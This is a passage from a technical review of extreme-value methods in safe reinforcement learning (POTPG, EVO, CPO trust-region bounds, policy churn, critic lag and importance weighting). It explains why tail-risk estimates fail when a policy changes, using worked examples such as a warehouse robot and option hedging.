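scale = (θ − 0.4)² + 2, with ξ fixed at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.

Davar and colleagues minimised CVaR(0.002), the mean of the worst 0.2% of costs, in a problem where the best policy is θ = 0.4. They used 2,000 episodes per estimate, so the ordinary estimate averages only the four highest costs. With ξ = 0.8, there is a 59% chance that none of the 2,000 costs exceeds the true CVaR, in which case the average is too low. POTPG could use up to about 420 costs instead of four.

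Over 50 runs, POTPG approached the best θ faster than the ordinary method, and its advantage grew with ξ. Its CVaR estimates were also generally more accurate, although both methods' estimates still had some error after reaching the best policy. Davar and colleagues acknowledge that the test was the most favourable case possible for POTPG, because the costs followed a GPD exactly above every threshold.

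The second experiment used a more realistic distribution. In it, a financial institution has sold an option and must pay the buyer if a share price ends above a set level after 26 weeks. The institution can reduce its risk by buying other options, but these are expensive. The policy has a single parameter, which sets how much protection to buy, and the aim was to minimise the CVaR(0.001) of the final loss. To find the best parameter value, Davar and colleagues simulated one million price paths for each of several values and averaged the 1,000 largest losses. The best value was about 0.60, with a CVaR of 40.4.

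Davar and colleagues then trained with 1,000 or 10,000 paths per estimate, which leaves one or ten observations in the tail, respectively. POTPG again had smaller errors than the ordinary method, especially with 1,000 paths. Neither method reached the best parameter value, which they explain by noting that both are biased in samples of this size.

The CVaR estimates had large errors. Over 100 runs, the root-mean-square error was at least about 17 with 1,000 paths and at least about 7 with 10,000, so even the better method's error was roughly 40% and 18%, respectively, of the true value of 40.4. POTPG can still use such estimates to train in the right direction, because it needs only the difference between two estimates that share the same random numbers, and much of the error may cancel when one is subtracted from the other. That cancellation doesn't occur when an estimate is used to state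 the size of the tail.

### From one parameter to a neural network

POTPG needs an extra batch of episodes for every policy parameter. Pérez Mendoza and Godin apply the same idea to a network with four hidden layers of 56 units, which has nearly 10,000 parameters. They write the CVaR estimate as a formula in the simulated losses and use standard software to calculate its gradient with respect to all parameters at once. This works because the simulator and the moment estimator are differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in the network would alter each loss, then σ and ξ, and finally CVaR. Each gradient calculation treats the threshold as fixed.

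The program also restricts ξ to values from 0 to just below 0.5. In a two-parameter test where losses exactly followed a GPD with ξ = 0.4, training started at (4, −3) and reached (1.99, −0.99), close to the best policy at (2, −1). Training with the ordinary CVaR estimate followed a similar path, so the new calculation worked in this test but showed no advantage over the ordinary one.

The main experiment again involved an option seller. The share price started at 100, and the seller had to pay if it ended above 140 after 63 trading days. The price usually needed a sudden jump to rise that far, and the simulated market produced such a jump about once in ten years. Two identical networks learned to minimise the CVaR(0.001) of the final loss, one using the ordinary estimate and the other using the GPD. Over four runs, the GPD version improved faster during the first 15 passes through the training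 data and varied less between runs. After about 20 passes, the two versions had similar CVaR(0.001) on validation data.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested the trained policies on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 extreme ones. A path counted as extreme if the payment to the buyer was in the highest 0.1%. The figures are final losses, so negative values are gains:

| Loss | Ordinary paths: usual CVaR | Ordinary paths: GPD | Extreme paths: usual CVaR | Extreme paths: GPD |
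|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On ordinary paths the two policies were almost equal, but on extreme paths the GPD version lost over 40% less on average. Only one path in a thousand is extreme, so reducing the loss on each by 7.46 changes the overall mean by less than 0.01.

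Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the second test does not show an equal fall in risk under the original market distribution. They chose the paths with the largest payments, but CVaR(0.001) averages the losses on the paths where the policy itself does worst, which may be different paths. Those worst paths have the highest average loss of any set with the same total probability, so the true CVaR(0.001) is at least 17.49 for one policy and at least 10.03 for the other. A smaller lower bound does not prove a smaller CVaR, and the similar validation results suggest that the two values may be close.

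The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. If the GPD helps because tail observations are scarce, its advantage should shrink as data accumulate. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained with 50,000 to 400,000 paths, which puts 50 to 400 losses in the worst 0.1%, and the GPD version did better on extreme paths every time. Its objective also uses many losses below the worst 0.1%, since the threshold can be as low as the 80th percentile. Learning from these more common losses may have changed the policy's behaviour even if the estimated tail was inaccurate.

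### EVO: a tail margin on top of the mean

POTPG and its successor minimise tail risk but have no cost limit. Extreme Value policy Optimization (EVO) is designed for constrained problems like the warehouse robot's. Gao and colleagues presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning and claimed that it guarantees strict constraint satisfaction at what they call a zero-violation quantile level.

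EVO extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits expected cost and allows only a small change of policy at each update. Write J for the expected discounted cost, ζ for the share of costs above J, and p for the tail level that the constraint should cover. EVO requires

J + (σ/ξ) · ((ζ/p)^ξ − 1) ≤ d.

This is the usual GPD quantile formula with the threshold u set to the mean cost. The second term acts as a safety margin, so the limit on expected cost becomes d minus the margin.

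Suppose the limit is 25 and the mean cost is 15, with 40% of costs above the mean. With scale σ = 10, shape ξ = 0.2 and exceedance probability p = 0.1, the margin is 50 × (4^0.2 − 1), or about 16. CPO would accept this policy because its mean is below 25, but EVO would reject it because the mean plus the margin is about 31. If the tail kept its shape, the mean would have to fall to about 9 for EVO to accept the policy.

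At each update, EVO runs the current policy, collects the costs above the mean and adds reweighted costs from earlier policies to enlarge the sample. It fits σ and ξ by maximum likelihood, calculates the margin and updates the policy under the tightened limit. Gao and colleagues found that the fitting took about eight seconds in total during a 12-hour training run.

EVO also uses GPDs to decide which stored experience to replay. It fits one to high costs and another to samples with unusually high reward. Each stored sample receives a priority

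priority = ω_r + ω_c,

where ω_r and ω_c are its quantile levels under the reward and cost GPDs. A sample near the top of the fitted cost tail has ω_c close to 1, so the algorithm replays it more often than one just above the mean.

### The tail level does not stay fixed

The GPD quantile limits the frequency of high costs only at a particular tail level. EVO does not hold p constant. The algorithm controls ν = ζ − p, the probability between the threshold and the target quantile, and adjusts it according to the mean cost:

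ν ← max( ν + α·(J − d), 0 ), where α is a learning rate.

ν rises and the margin grows when the mean exceeds the limit, and ν falls when the mean is below it. At ν = 0 the margin disappears and only the limit on expected cost remains.

The constraint and this rule work against each other, because any positive margin requires a mean below d, which makes the rule reduce the margin. If training continues long enough, the margin should shrink towards zero while the policy stays within its limit. In practice, a low learning rate may preserve the margin for a long time. Even then, EVO has no setting that lets an operator request that cost exceed the limit in at most one episode in 10,000.

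### A threshold at the mean and twenty samples

EVO fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the costs that exceed their mean. Extreme value theory justifies this distribution for excesses over a high threshold, and the mean is not a high threshold. Using the mean gives EVO more data, because a large share of costs usually lies above it, but the fitted curve then describes mostly ordinary episodes.

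Suppose episode costs follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses over 15 by matching their mean and variance gives σ = 5.49 and ξ = −0.376. At p = 0.1, the fitted quantile is 21.6 and the true one is 21.4. The fit is poor further out in the tail, because it rules out costs above 29.6, while about one episode in 570 has a cost above that limit.

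The distribution that EVO fits by maximum likelihood always extends at least as far as the largest cost in its sample, but a sample of 20 excesses from this distribution has only a 7% chance of containing one above 29.6. Gao and colleagues used 20 samples per fit in their main comparison and also tried 10, 50 and 100. EVO satisfied the cost limit with as few as 10 samples on one navigation task, but on another it did so consistently only with more than 20.

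With 20 excesses and a true ξ of 0.2, a 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.33 to 0.73. In the earlier example, with σ = 10 and ζ = 0.4, the margin at p = 0.1 would lie between 11 and 24, which is rough but usable. At p = 0.0001, the same range of ξ gives margins from 28 to 5,800. These intervals may be too narrow, because the large-sample formula is unreliable for 20 observations. EVO can therefore work well with tiny samples at mild tail levels, but that success does not justify trusting a similar fit far into the tail.

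### What the theorems cover

The first theorem bounds the expected cost of the updated policy:

J_new ≤ d − M + 2γ·A·D_TV / (1 − γ)².

M is the GPD margin, A is the largest expected change in future cost from following the new policy for one step, and D_TV is the average difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities. CPO has the same bound without M. If M is at least as large as the last term, it offsets that term and J_new ≤ d. Gao and colleagues call the corresponding values of ν the zero-violation range.

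Violation here means a mean cost above the limit. With a limit of 25, the earlier policy that has a cost of 200 in 2.5% of episodes would therefore count as having zero violation.

The required margin may also be impossible to provide. EVO's experiments used the same discount factor and limit on policy change as MICE's, so the last term can again reach about 1,400 times A. Since expected cost cannot be negative, M cannot exceed d = 25, and a margin of 25 covers the largest permitted change only if A is below 0.018. The experiments also set ν by the adaptive rule rather than the theorem's formula. The theorem's margin is defined for the new policy, while the fit uses costs collected before the update.

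The second theorem bounds the probability that an episode's cost exceeds d. If the mean plus the GPD margin is truly at most d, then P(C > d) is at most ζ − ν, by the definition of a quantile. Gao and colleagues compare this with ζ, the corresponding limit when only the mean is below d, and conclude that EVO's violation probability is lower by ν. But both figures are upper limits, and a policy trained on expected cost may violate the constraint far less often than its limit allows, so EVO's lower limit does not prove that its policy is safer.

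The theorem's formula also contains a questionable substitution. To calculate ζ, it puts the mean cost J into the GPD that describes excesses above J:

ζ = (1 + ξ·J/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This formula would be correct if total cost, measured from zero, followed the same GPD as the excesses, but by threshold stability the scale must change with the threshold unless ξ = 0. In the example with J = 15, σ = 10 and ξ = 0.2, the formula gives ζ = 0.27, while the true fraction of costs above the mean is 0.40. The resulting limit on violations is too low even without sampling error.

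According to a third theorem, EVO's quantile estimate has lower variance than one from quantile regression. The proof repeats EVAC's comparison, using N for the total number of samples in one formula and the number of excesses in the other, so it overstates the advantage in the same way.

### EVO's results

Gao and colleagues tested EVO on four navigation and four locomotion tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25, six random seeds per method and ten million training steps per run. They compared it with CPO, WCSAC (which uses a Gaussian critic), and Saute and Simmer, which both add the remaining cost budget to the state.

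On the navigation tasks, the initial policies exceeded the cost limit, but EVO's average cost soon fell below it and stayed there for the rest of training. On the locomotion tasks, the average was below the limit throughout. EVO's return on the navigation tasks was similar to CPO's and higher than that of Saute and WCSAC. CPO had a higher return on one navigation task but exceeded the cost limit there. WCSAC had substantial violations on two of the eight tasks. Keeping the average within the limit with little loss of return is a real achievement, since many constrained algorithms repeatedly overshoot.

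These curves show average cost and its spread, not how often individual episodes exceeded 25. Gao and colleagues measured the proportion of episodes with a violation, but they report it only as part of a combined score, average return divided by the violation rate plus a constant. EVO had the highest score on seven of the eight tasks. Its lead was clear on one navigation task, at 0.275 against 0.192 for the next method, and negligible on HalfCheetah, at 0.233 against 0.231. Readers cannot recover the violation rates from the published scores because these are normalised and combine return with safety.

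Gao and colleagues also tested the algorithm with parts removed or replaced. When they used a constant margin instead of the GPD margin, the policy still satisfied the cost limit but earned less reward. Satisfying the limit therefore did not require a tail model. The GPD margin seems to help by avoiding needless caution, since it is large when high costs are common and small when they are not. Removing the prioritised replay also made performance worse.

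To check the model itself, Gao and colleagues fitted a GPD and a Gaussian to costs from training and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each fit with the data. This test measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative probabilities, and the GPD generally had the smaller gap. They used the same data for fitting and testing, which makes any flexible curve appear to fit better than it would on new data.

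The test is also insensitive to the far tail. If cost exceeds some high value in 1% of episodes and the fitted curve gives 0.1%, the curve is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009. A slight misfit among ordinary costs would easily produce a larger gap. The GPD's smaller gap therefore shows that it describes the training costs better than a Gaussian does, but not how accurate it is at p = 0.001.

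### Better training or a valid bound?

The methods differ in where their tail data come from and in how directly anyone compared the estimates with outcomes:

| Method | Data for the GPD | Tail level | Comparison of the tail model with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVAC | The critic's own predictions above q(0.04) | 0.05 in most tests | Predicted and observed returns from one starting state, averaged over all levels |
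| POTPG | Total costs from 1,000 to 10,000 fresh episodes | 0.002 and 0.001 | Known CVaR in one test, a million simulated paths per setting in the other |
| Neural-network successor | Total losses from fresh simulated paths | 0.01 and 0.001 | Policies compared on new paths, without a test of the GPD estimate |
| EVO | Costs above the mean, some from earlier policies | Changes during training | Fit to training costs |

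There is fairly good evidence that these methods improve training. EVAC's agents avoided penalised behaviour, POTPG found better policies from few tail observations, and EVO kept average cost below its limit on eight tasks. The neural-network successor lost less on extreme price paths, but it was not shown to lose less in the worst 0.1% of its own outcomes.

None of the experiments establishes a valid tail bound, because all of these methods use a point estimate of the quantile or CVaR instead of an upper confidence limit. POTPG's hedging experiment comes closest, because it compares the estimate with a reliable reference at the intended tail level. Its estimated CVaR was still wrong by about 40% with 1,000 paths, even though the policy stayed fixed while each batch was collected, simulation took little compute, and the loss was continuous.

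## Why does a tail estimate fail when the policy changes?

After a training algorithm uses its tail estimate to change the policy, the estimate still describes the old policy, which no longer controls the robot. The resulting error can be far larger than the sampling error that a confidence interval covers.

### The feedback loop

At every update, EVO tightens the cost limit by a margin fitted to costs from before the update. This margin applies to the policy that was just replaced. The next round measures the new policy, but only to replace it too, so EVO never has a bound for the policy that is about to run. The limit theorem that Gao and colleagues cite assumes that costs are independent and come from a single distribution, which can hold within one round at best.

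The people around a robot can create a second feedback loop by reacting to it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that needs to know how far a pedestrian may stray from a predicted path. The car uses that distance to choose its plan, but the pedestrian's path depends on how the car drives. Records of people crossing in front of a slow car are poor evidence of how people behave when a car accelerates. This mismatch also invalidates conformal guarantees, which assume that the calibration data resemble the data met in use.

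### A safer robot with a worse tail

Suppose the warehouse robot's old policy makes it scrape along the shelves, where people pick goods. Its costs exceed 25 in 5% of episodes, and the excesses follow the GPD fitted earlier, with σ = 8 and ξ = 0.2. The operator runs 16,000 episodes, which lowers the upper bound on q(0.0001) to 150, so the requirement appears to hold.

After further training, the new policy keeps to the middle of the aisle, and its costs exceed 25 in only 1% of ordinary episodes. But it cuts a blind corner to save time, and in 1 of 2,000 episodes it meets a group of people there and gets stuck beside them for 400 steps.

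The average cost falls because the corner adds 400/2,000 = 0.2 to the mean, while the reduction in ordinary high-cost episodes lowers it by at least 0.4. But the new policy exceeds 150 five times as often as the operator allows, and q(0.0001) has risen from 124 to 400.

The operator now runs 500 episodes of the new policy. The chance that none of them contains a corner incident is

(1 − 1/2,000)^500 = 0.78.

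In that case the sample contains about five costs above 25, all of them mild. If the fit again gives σ = 8 and ξ = 0.2, the estimated quantile is about 85, which looks like an improvement on 124. It takes about 6,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident, and a learning agent would normally have changed its policy many times by then.

The sensor fault in the earlier example was also missing from the sample, but a larger sample would eventually have contained it. Here even a million episodes under the old policy would not help, because the old policy never cuts the corner.

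### The assumptions that break

A policy update changes the distribution of costs. Suppose one corner incident turns up in the 500 new episodes, and the operator pools them with the 16,000 old ones. The observed frequency is 1 in 16,500, which appears to meet the requirement, although the true rate is 1 in 2,000.

Batches also depend on each other, because the costs in one batch determine which policy produces the next. If a batch happens to include few crowded shifts, the fitted bound is too low, the update permits a riskier policy, and the next batch has higher costs. The standard error (1 + ξ)/√k has no term for this feedback. Training may also favour policies whose tails are underestimated, just as it favours actions whose costs are underestimated.

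The quantile formula also depends on the exceedance rate ζ, which here is the share of costs above 25. If an update doubles ζ from 5% to 10% and leaves the excesses unchanged, q(0.0001) rises from 124 to 144. An algorithm that keeps using the old ζ still computes 124.

Changes in the tail's shape are harder to notice. Suppose an update cuts the exceedance rate from 5% to 1% but raises ξ from 0.2 to 0.44. High-cost episodes become rarer, yet q(0.0001) rises from 124 to about 145. With five exceedances in 500 episodes, the standard error of ξ is above 0.5, so the operator would almost certainly miss the increase in ξ.

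### Small updates can still multiply rare events

Many algorithms limit how far one update may move the policy, usually through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Treat each complete episode x as one outcome. The divergence of the new policy from the old is

KL = Σ P_new(x) · ln( P_new(x) / P_old(x) ), summed over all possible episodes.

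Suppose this whole-episode divergence is 0.01, which sounds small. Take a harmful event with probability a = 0.0001 under the old policy and b under the new one. Sorting all episodes into two groups, with and without the event, cannot increase the divergence, so

b · ln(b/a) + (1 − b) · ln( (1 − b)/(1 − a) ) ≤ 0.01.

At b = 0.00376, the two terms are about 0.0136 and −0.0037, so their sum reaches the allowed limit. The event's probability can therefore rise to about 0.0038, 38 times its old value.

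A policy can reach this limit. Suppose the robot decides at random, at the start of each episode, whether to take a shortcut that always ends in harm. If the old policy takes it with probability 0.0001, the new one takes it with probability 0.0038, and nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.01. To guarantee that this probability at most doubles, the whole-episode divergence would have to stay below about 0.00004.

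The direction of the divergence also matters. CPO measures the new policy's divergence from the old, while Bharadhwaj and colleagues measure the reverse. With the two policies' roles exchanged, the same calculation allows a probability of 0.0105. The two directions behave much alike in training because algorithms usually replace both with the same quadratic approximation, but the rare-event probabilities they allow differ by a factor of almost three.

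In practice the limit applies to each step, not to the whole episode. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of all its actions and transitions. The starting states and transitions follow the same rules under both policies, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

KL(episode) = Σ E[ KL at the state reached at step t ], summed over t, with states drawn from the new policy.

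At 0.01 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps has a divergence of 10. If an event has probability 0.0001 under the old policy and is certain under the new one (b = 1), the two-group formula gives ln(1/0.0001) = 9.2. This is below 10, so the limit allows that change in one update.

This is a worst case. Most updates of this size will leave a particular rare event almost unchanged, but the limit still allows updates that change it substantially.

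CPO's limit is weaker still, because it averages the divergence over the states that the old policy visits. Suppose the approach to the blind corner makes up one in 10,000 of those states, and an update raises the probability of cutting the corner from 0.01 to 1. The divergence at that state is ln(100) ≈ 4.6, but it adds only 0.00046 to the average, less than 5% of an allowance of 0.01. The limit therefore allows the largest policy changes in the states that the old data cover least.

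### What the trust-region bound covers

CPO comes with a theorem about the cost of the updated policy, and engineers sometimes cite it as a safety guarantee. It has the form

J_new ≤ J_est + 2γ · A · D_TV / (1 − γ)².

J_new is the new policy's expected discounted cost, and J_est estimates it from states the old policy visited. As in EVO's version of the bound, A measures the one-step change in future cost, and D_TV measures the change in action probabilities. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that J_est uses samples only from the old policy and matches the true cost and its gradient at that policy. J_est is therefore accurate for a small enough step. The last term in the bound accounts for the error in J_est.

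That term is large because the new policy visits different states. A change in action probabilities can shift the discounted distribution of visited states by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times D_TV, or 198 · D_TV at γ = 0.99. Each unit of shift can change the average cost by as much as A, and a further factor of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 converts the average into a discounted total. Together they give

2γ/(1 − γ)² = 198 × 100 = 19,800.

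A KL limit of 0.01 allows D_TV to reach √(0.01/2) = 0.071, which gives an upper bound of 14 on the shift in the state distribution. The shift is the sum of absolute differences in probability, so it can never exceed 2, the value for two policies that have no states in common. At these settings, the bound would hold even if the new policy visited none of the old policy's states.

The last term is again 1,400 times A. When A is above about 0.07, this term exceeds the warehouse robot's maximum discounted cost, so the bound is uninformative.

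Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that would keep every policy within the cost limit, but they note that its penalty on policy change is so steep for discount factors near 1 that the steps would be too small to be practical. In CPO, they replace the penalty with a trust region, a fixed limit on the KL divergence, and accept the possible violation given by the last term.

A much tighter version would still concern expected cost. The new warehouse policy has a lower mean cost than the old one, so it could pass any test of the mean and still violate the operator's requirement. *TRC* (2023) combines a trust region with CVaR, a measure closer to the operator's concern. But the KL calculation applies to any trust region, whatever cost measure is used with it.

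### How fast policies change in practice

An update can also change the policy in states that were not in the data used for that update. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, using Atari agents that estimate the value of each action and take the highest. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, although each DoubleDQN update used only 32 stored steps. At DoubleDQN's rate, ten million updates would change the preferred action in an average state about 900,000 times.

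Specialists did not expect policies to change this quickly. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. In the game Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states after performance had stopped improving, so a flat learning curve does not mean that the policy has settled.

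Churn persisted both when Schaul and colleagues trained on a fixed distribution of data and when they replaced the critic's moving targets with complete observed returns. It fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. They think the most likely cause is large, noisy updates to deep networks.

The figures count changes in the preferred action, not changes in outcome. Churn was lower when a modified algorithm widened the gaps between estimated action values, so many of the changes are probably between actions with nearly equal estimates. Such changes may be harmless for average performance, but two routes with nearly equal estimated value can have very different tails if only one of them passes the blind corner.

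Churn also affects algorithms that are designed to change the policy slowly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of each sampled action. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, argue that a policy can respect this limit on the current batch and silently exceed it in other states. To a first approximation,

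change at state s̄ ≈ (overlap of the network's gradients at s̄ and s) × (size of the push at s),

where s is a state in the batch and s̄ is any other state. If the network treats the blind corner much like an open aisle, a lesson learned in the aisle changes behaviour at the corner.

About one in 5,000 of the new policy's steps occurs in a corner incident, so 95% of random batches of 256 steps contain none. Nearly every change in how the robot acts during such an incident would then be a side effect of learning about other situations.

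Tang and Berseth found churn in PPO and in two continuous-control algorithms, including SAC, the basis for WCSAC and OQ-SAC. Changes in the critic alter the policy, which then alters the critic's targets, and these changes can amplify each other. Penalizing output changes on a separate batch reduced churn and usually raised returns. The experiments did not measure safety costs, so the penalty's effect on the tail is unknown.

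### A critic that follows a moving target

*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) points out that changing the policy can change the values a critic is supposed to learn, even in a fixed environment. If the true cost rises by 0.1 at each policy update and the critic removes 1% of its error each time, its estimate settles about 10 below the true cost and stays there for as long as the cost keeps rising.

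Sudden changes are worse for a tail estimate than gradual ones. The paper cites a bound by Hadiji and colleagues (2026) that depends on the sum of squared changes in the target. Ten changes of 1 contribute 10 to the sum, while a single change of 10 contributes 100. A policy that starts cutting a blind corner produces a single large change.

The lag is probably greatest for rare events. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) analyses a critic that is linear in its learned features. Training reduces the critic's error at a rate that depends on how much the features vary in the data, while drift in the targets can increase that error. Such a critic would correct its error on a feature present only in corner incidents roughly 5,000 times more slowly than on one present at every step.

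The training loss may not reveal the lag, because the critic's targets contain its own errors. If its estimates are 50 too low in two consecutive states and the discount factor is 0.99, the first estimate differs from its target by only 50 − 0.99 × 50 = 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that on an incomplete dataset, a critic's estimates can match their targets exactly and still be wrong by any amount.

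Critic errors feed back into the policy. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) considers policies that multiply an action's original probability by e^(βQ) and then rescale, where Q is the critic's estimate of the action's value and β sets how strongly the policy responds to it. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the multiplier and the rescaling can each be wrong by a factor of up to e^(βε), so an action's probability can be wrong by a factor of up to e^(2βε). With β = 10, that factor is about 7 for ε = 0.1 and about 22,000 for ε = 0.5. A lower β reduces this error, but the policy then improves less even when the critic is accurate.

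*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) includes a bound on the error of a critic that follows a changing policy. The bound allows the random errors of the critic and the policy to be correlated, which is realistic because both usually learn from the same episodes. But it assumes a well-behaved critic loss in the region that training visits, and it limits only average error, so it barely constrains the error in states that come up once in 2,000 episodes.

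### Safer policies produce fewer tail data

When training succeeds, high costs become rare, leaving little data for estimating the tail. Gao and colleagues observed this with EVO, where the GPD fit became too sensitive to individual values without added samples from earlier policies. If the warehouse robot's exceedance rate fell from 5% to 0.1%, a batch of 2,000 episodes would contain about two exceedances instead of 100. Collecting 100 would take about 100,000 episodes.

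In the Pong experiment in *Trial without Error* (2017), a human overseer blocked actions that the researchers had defined as catastrophic, and the agent received a penalty for attempting them. Early in training, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, but the rate fell to about one in 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid such actions. The overseer needed four hours to label 120 catastrophic examples early on, and would have needed about 110 days at the later rate.

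A critic can stop predicting failures once they no longer appear in its training data. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) demonstrates this with a simple game. A player walks left or right on a hill and earns more reward higher up, but falls off if it goes too far. A standard deep Q-network soon learns to stop in time, but with further training it ends up walking towards the edge from every position.

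While the agent behaves safely, new experience replaces the old falls in the replay buffer. The network then learns only from safe positions, where higher positions are better, and wrongly predicts that the same holds at the edge. The agent has to fall again to relearn the danger. For the warehouse robot, a buffer that holds the latest 500 episodes contains no corner incidents after 500 episodes without one.

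A larger buffer only delays the problem. Even if the agent keeps all its experience, the share of failures in the training data approaches zero. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states from memory more often, but this did no better than the standard method. An agent that stores a separate value for each state does not forget in this way, but storing that many values is impractical for large problems.

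Their own remedy is a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. Half of each training batch for this network comes from a permanent store of dangerous states. In the hill game, every agent with this network stopped falling within 14 runs. Results elsewhere were mixed. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agents scored higher but had about as many catastrophes as before.

The second network depends on the policy too. Lipton and colleagues bound the reward lost through its errors. When the network is trained on states from the previous policy, a case they consider in an appendix, the bound gains an extra term proportional to the difference between the states that the old and new policies visit. Remembering past failures doesn't remove this term, because a new policy can reach dangers that no earlier policy encountered.

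### When the problem fades

If updates stop, new episodes all come from the same policy, and ordinary statistics apply again. In the Pong experiments, with learning switched on, the trained agent attempted a catastrophic action in about 1.2% of episodes when it sampled actions from its policy, and 7.9% when it always took the most probable action. With the learning rate set to zero, these rates fell to 0.3% and zero. *Trial without Error* attributes the higher rates during learning to forgetting.

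The risk also depends on when training stops. In an ordinary Pong agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued. An operator could therefore stop training when the probability was high, even if tests a few updates earlier had found it to be low.

The problem is also less serious when the relevant outcomes do not depend on the policy. If pedestrians ignore the car, their deviations from the predicted path have the same distribution however it drives, so a conformal bound on those deviations remains valid, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain. Similarly, in the hedging experiments with POTPG, the simulated share price did not react to the trader, so the exact loss of any new policy can be calculated from a stored price path. The warehouse operator cannot replay old episodes like this,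 because people step aside, stop or change direction when the robot comes near.

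## Can old data or a drifting tail model repair the estimate?

When old data no longer match the current policy, statisticians can reweight the data to represent the new policy, let the parameters of the tail model change over time, or take the worst case over all distributions close to the fitted one. Each method works for small or regular changes, but a policy update can change a 1,000-step episode too much or too abruptly for any of them, especially at a tail level of 0.0001.

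### Reweighting whole episodes

Suppose the operator has 16,000 recorded episodes from the old policy and wants to know how often the new policy would exceed a cost of 150. Importance weighting counts each old episode x with the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

As in the KL calculation for whole episodes, the starting states and transitions cancel, which leaves a product of action ratios:

w = Π π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t), multiplied over all steps t.

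Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply this weight to the event of interest:

P_new(C > 150) = E_old[ w · 1{C > 150} ],

where 1{C > 150} equals 1 if the episode's cost exceeds 150 and 0 otherwise. The operator needs only the recorded action probabilities, not a model of how people move around the robot. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, observe that an agent doesn't know how the world will respond to an action, but does know exactly how each candidate policy would choose its actions.

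The weights are correct on average but vary enormously. Suppose the squared action ratio averages 1.01 in every state. For a robot that adds Gaussian noise to a single steering command, this means shifting the average command by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Over an episode the squares multiply:

E_old[w²] = 1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000.

The average weight is still 1, so a few huge weights must balance many tiny ones. If the logarithm of w is roughly normal, the median weight is 0.007, and the heaviest episodes, about one in 1,200, carry half of the total weight. A common rule of thumb treats n old episodes as equivalent to n/E[w²] episodes of the new policy, so the operator's 16,000 episodes are equivalent to less than one.

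This update uses half of a trust-region limit of 0.01 per step. The same kind of update using the whole limit would have a second moment of about 485 million. Shorter episodes make the second moment much smaller. At a factor of 1.01 per step, it is only 7.3 after 200 steps.

The method also fails if the old policy never or rarely did what the new one does. Suppose the old policy had a blind-corner incident in one episode out of 10 million, while the new policy has one in 2,000. The weight of such an episode then averages 5,000. There is a 99.8% chance that the 16,000 old episodes contain no incident, which makes the estimated rate of these incidents 0. If they contain one with this weight, the estimated rate is 5,000/16,000, or 31%. Averaged over many such datasets, the estimate equals the true rate of 0.05%, but neither 0 nor 31% is close to it.

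Deterministic policies are an extreme case. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* that an old episode gets zero weight if it contains even one action that the new policy would never take. Tetteh and Fleming tested their robots with the average action at every step, which made the tested policy deterministic. A randomised policy with continuous controls would practically never have produced exactly those actions, so every old episode would have zero weight.

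### EVO's version of the weight

EVO adds costs from earlier policies to the sample for its GPD fit. Gao and colleagues first multiply each one by an action ratio:

C′ = ( π(a|s) / π_old(a|s) ) · C.

Here C is a cost accumulated over many steps, but the ratio corrects for only one action. It leaves out the robot's other choices and the change in the states it visits. This keeps the variance from exploding but leaves most of the policy change uncorrected.

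Using the whole-episode weight in this formula would not repair the tail, because the formula rescales the cost instead of changing how much the episode counts. Suppose 10% of old episodes cost 100 and the rest cost 0, and the new policy halves the frequency of the costly ones. Proper weighting keeps their cost at 100 and gives each a weight of 0.5, so 5% of episodes cost 100. EVO's formula turns each cost of 100 into 50, so 10% of episodes appear to cost 50. The mean is 5 either way, but with a threshold of 60, the rescaled sample contains no exceedances.

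Ratios above 1 cause the opposite error. A cost of 600 with a ratio of 2 becomes 1,200, which is more than the warehouse robot can incur. If every episode cost 100 under both policies, the rescaled costs would still vary, and the fitted GPD would describe the ratios rather than any harm.

Chandak and colleagues point out that, in general, importance-weighted returns correct only the mean. The consequences for EVO's tail fit are inferred from its published formula, not from experiments. Their practical size is unknown and may be small when successive policies are very similar. EVO also updates its policy with fresh on-policy samples, so the rescaled costs affect only the safety margin and the replay priorities. The old samples made the GPD fit less variable, but Gao and colleagues did not test whether they made it more accurate.

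A correct weighted fit would leave the costs alone. It would choose σ and ξ to maximise

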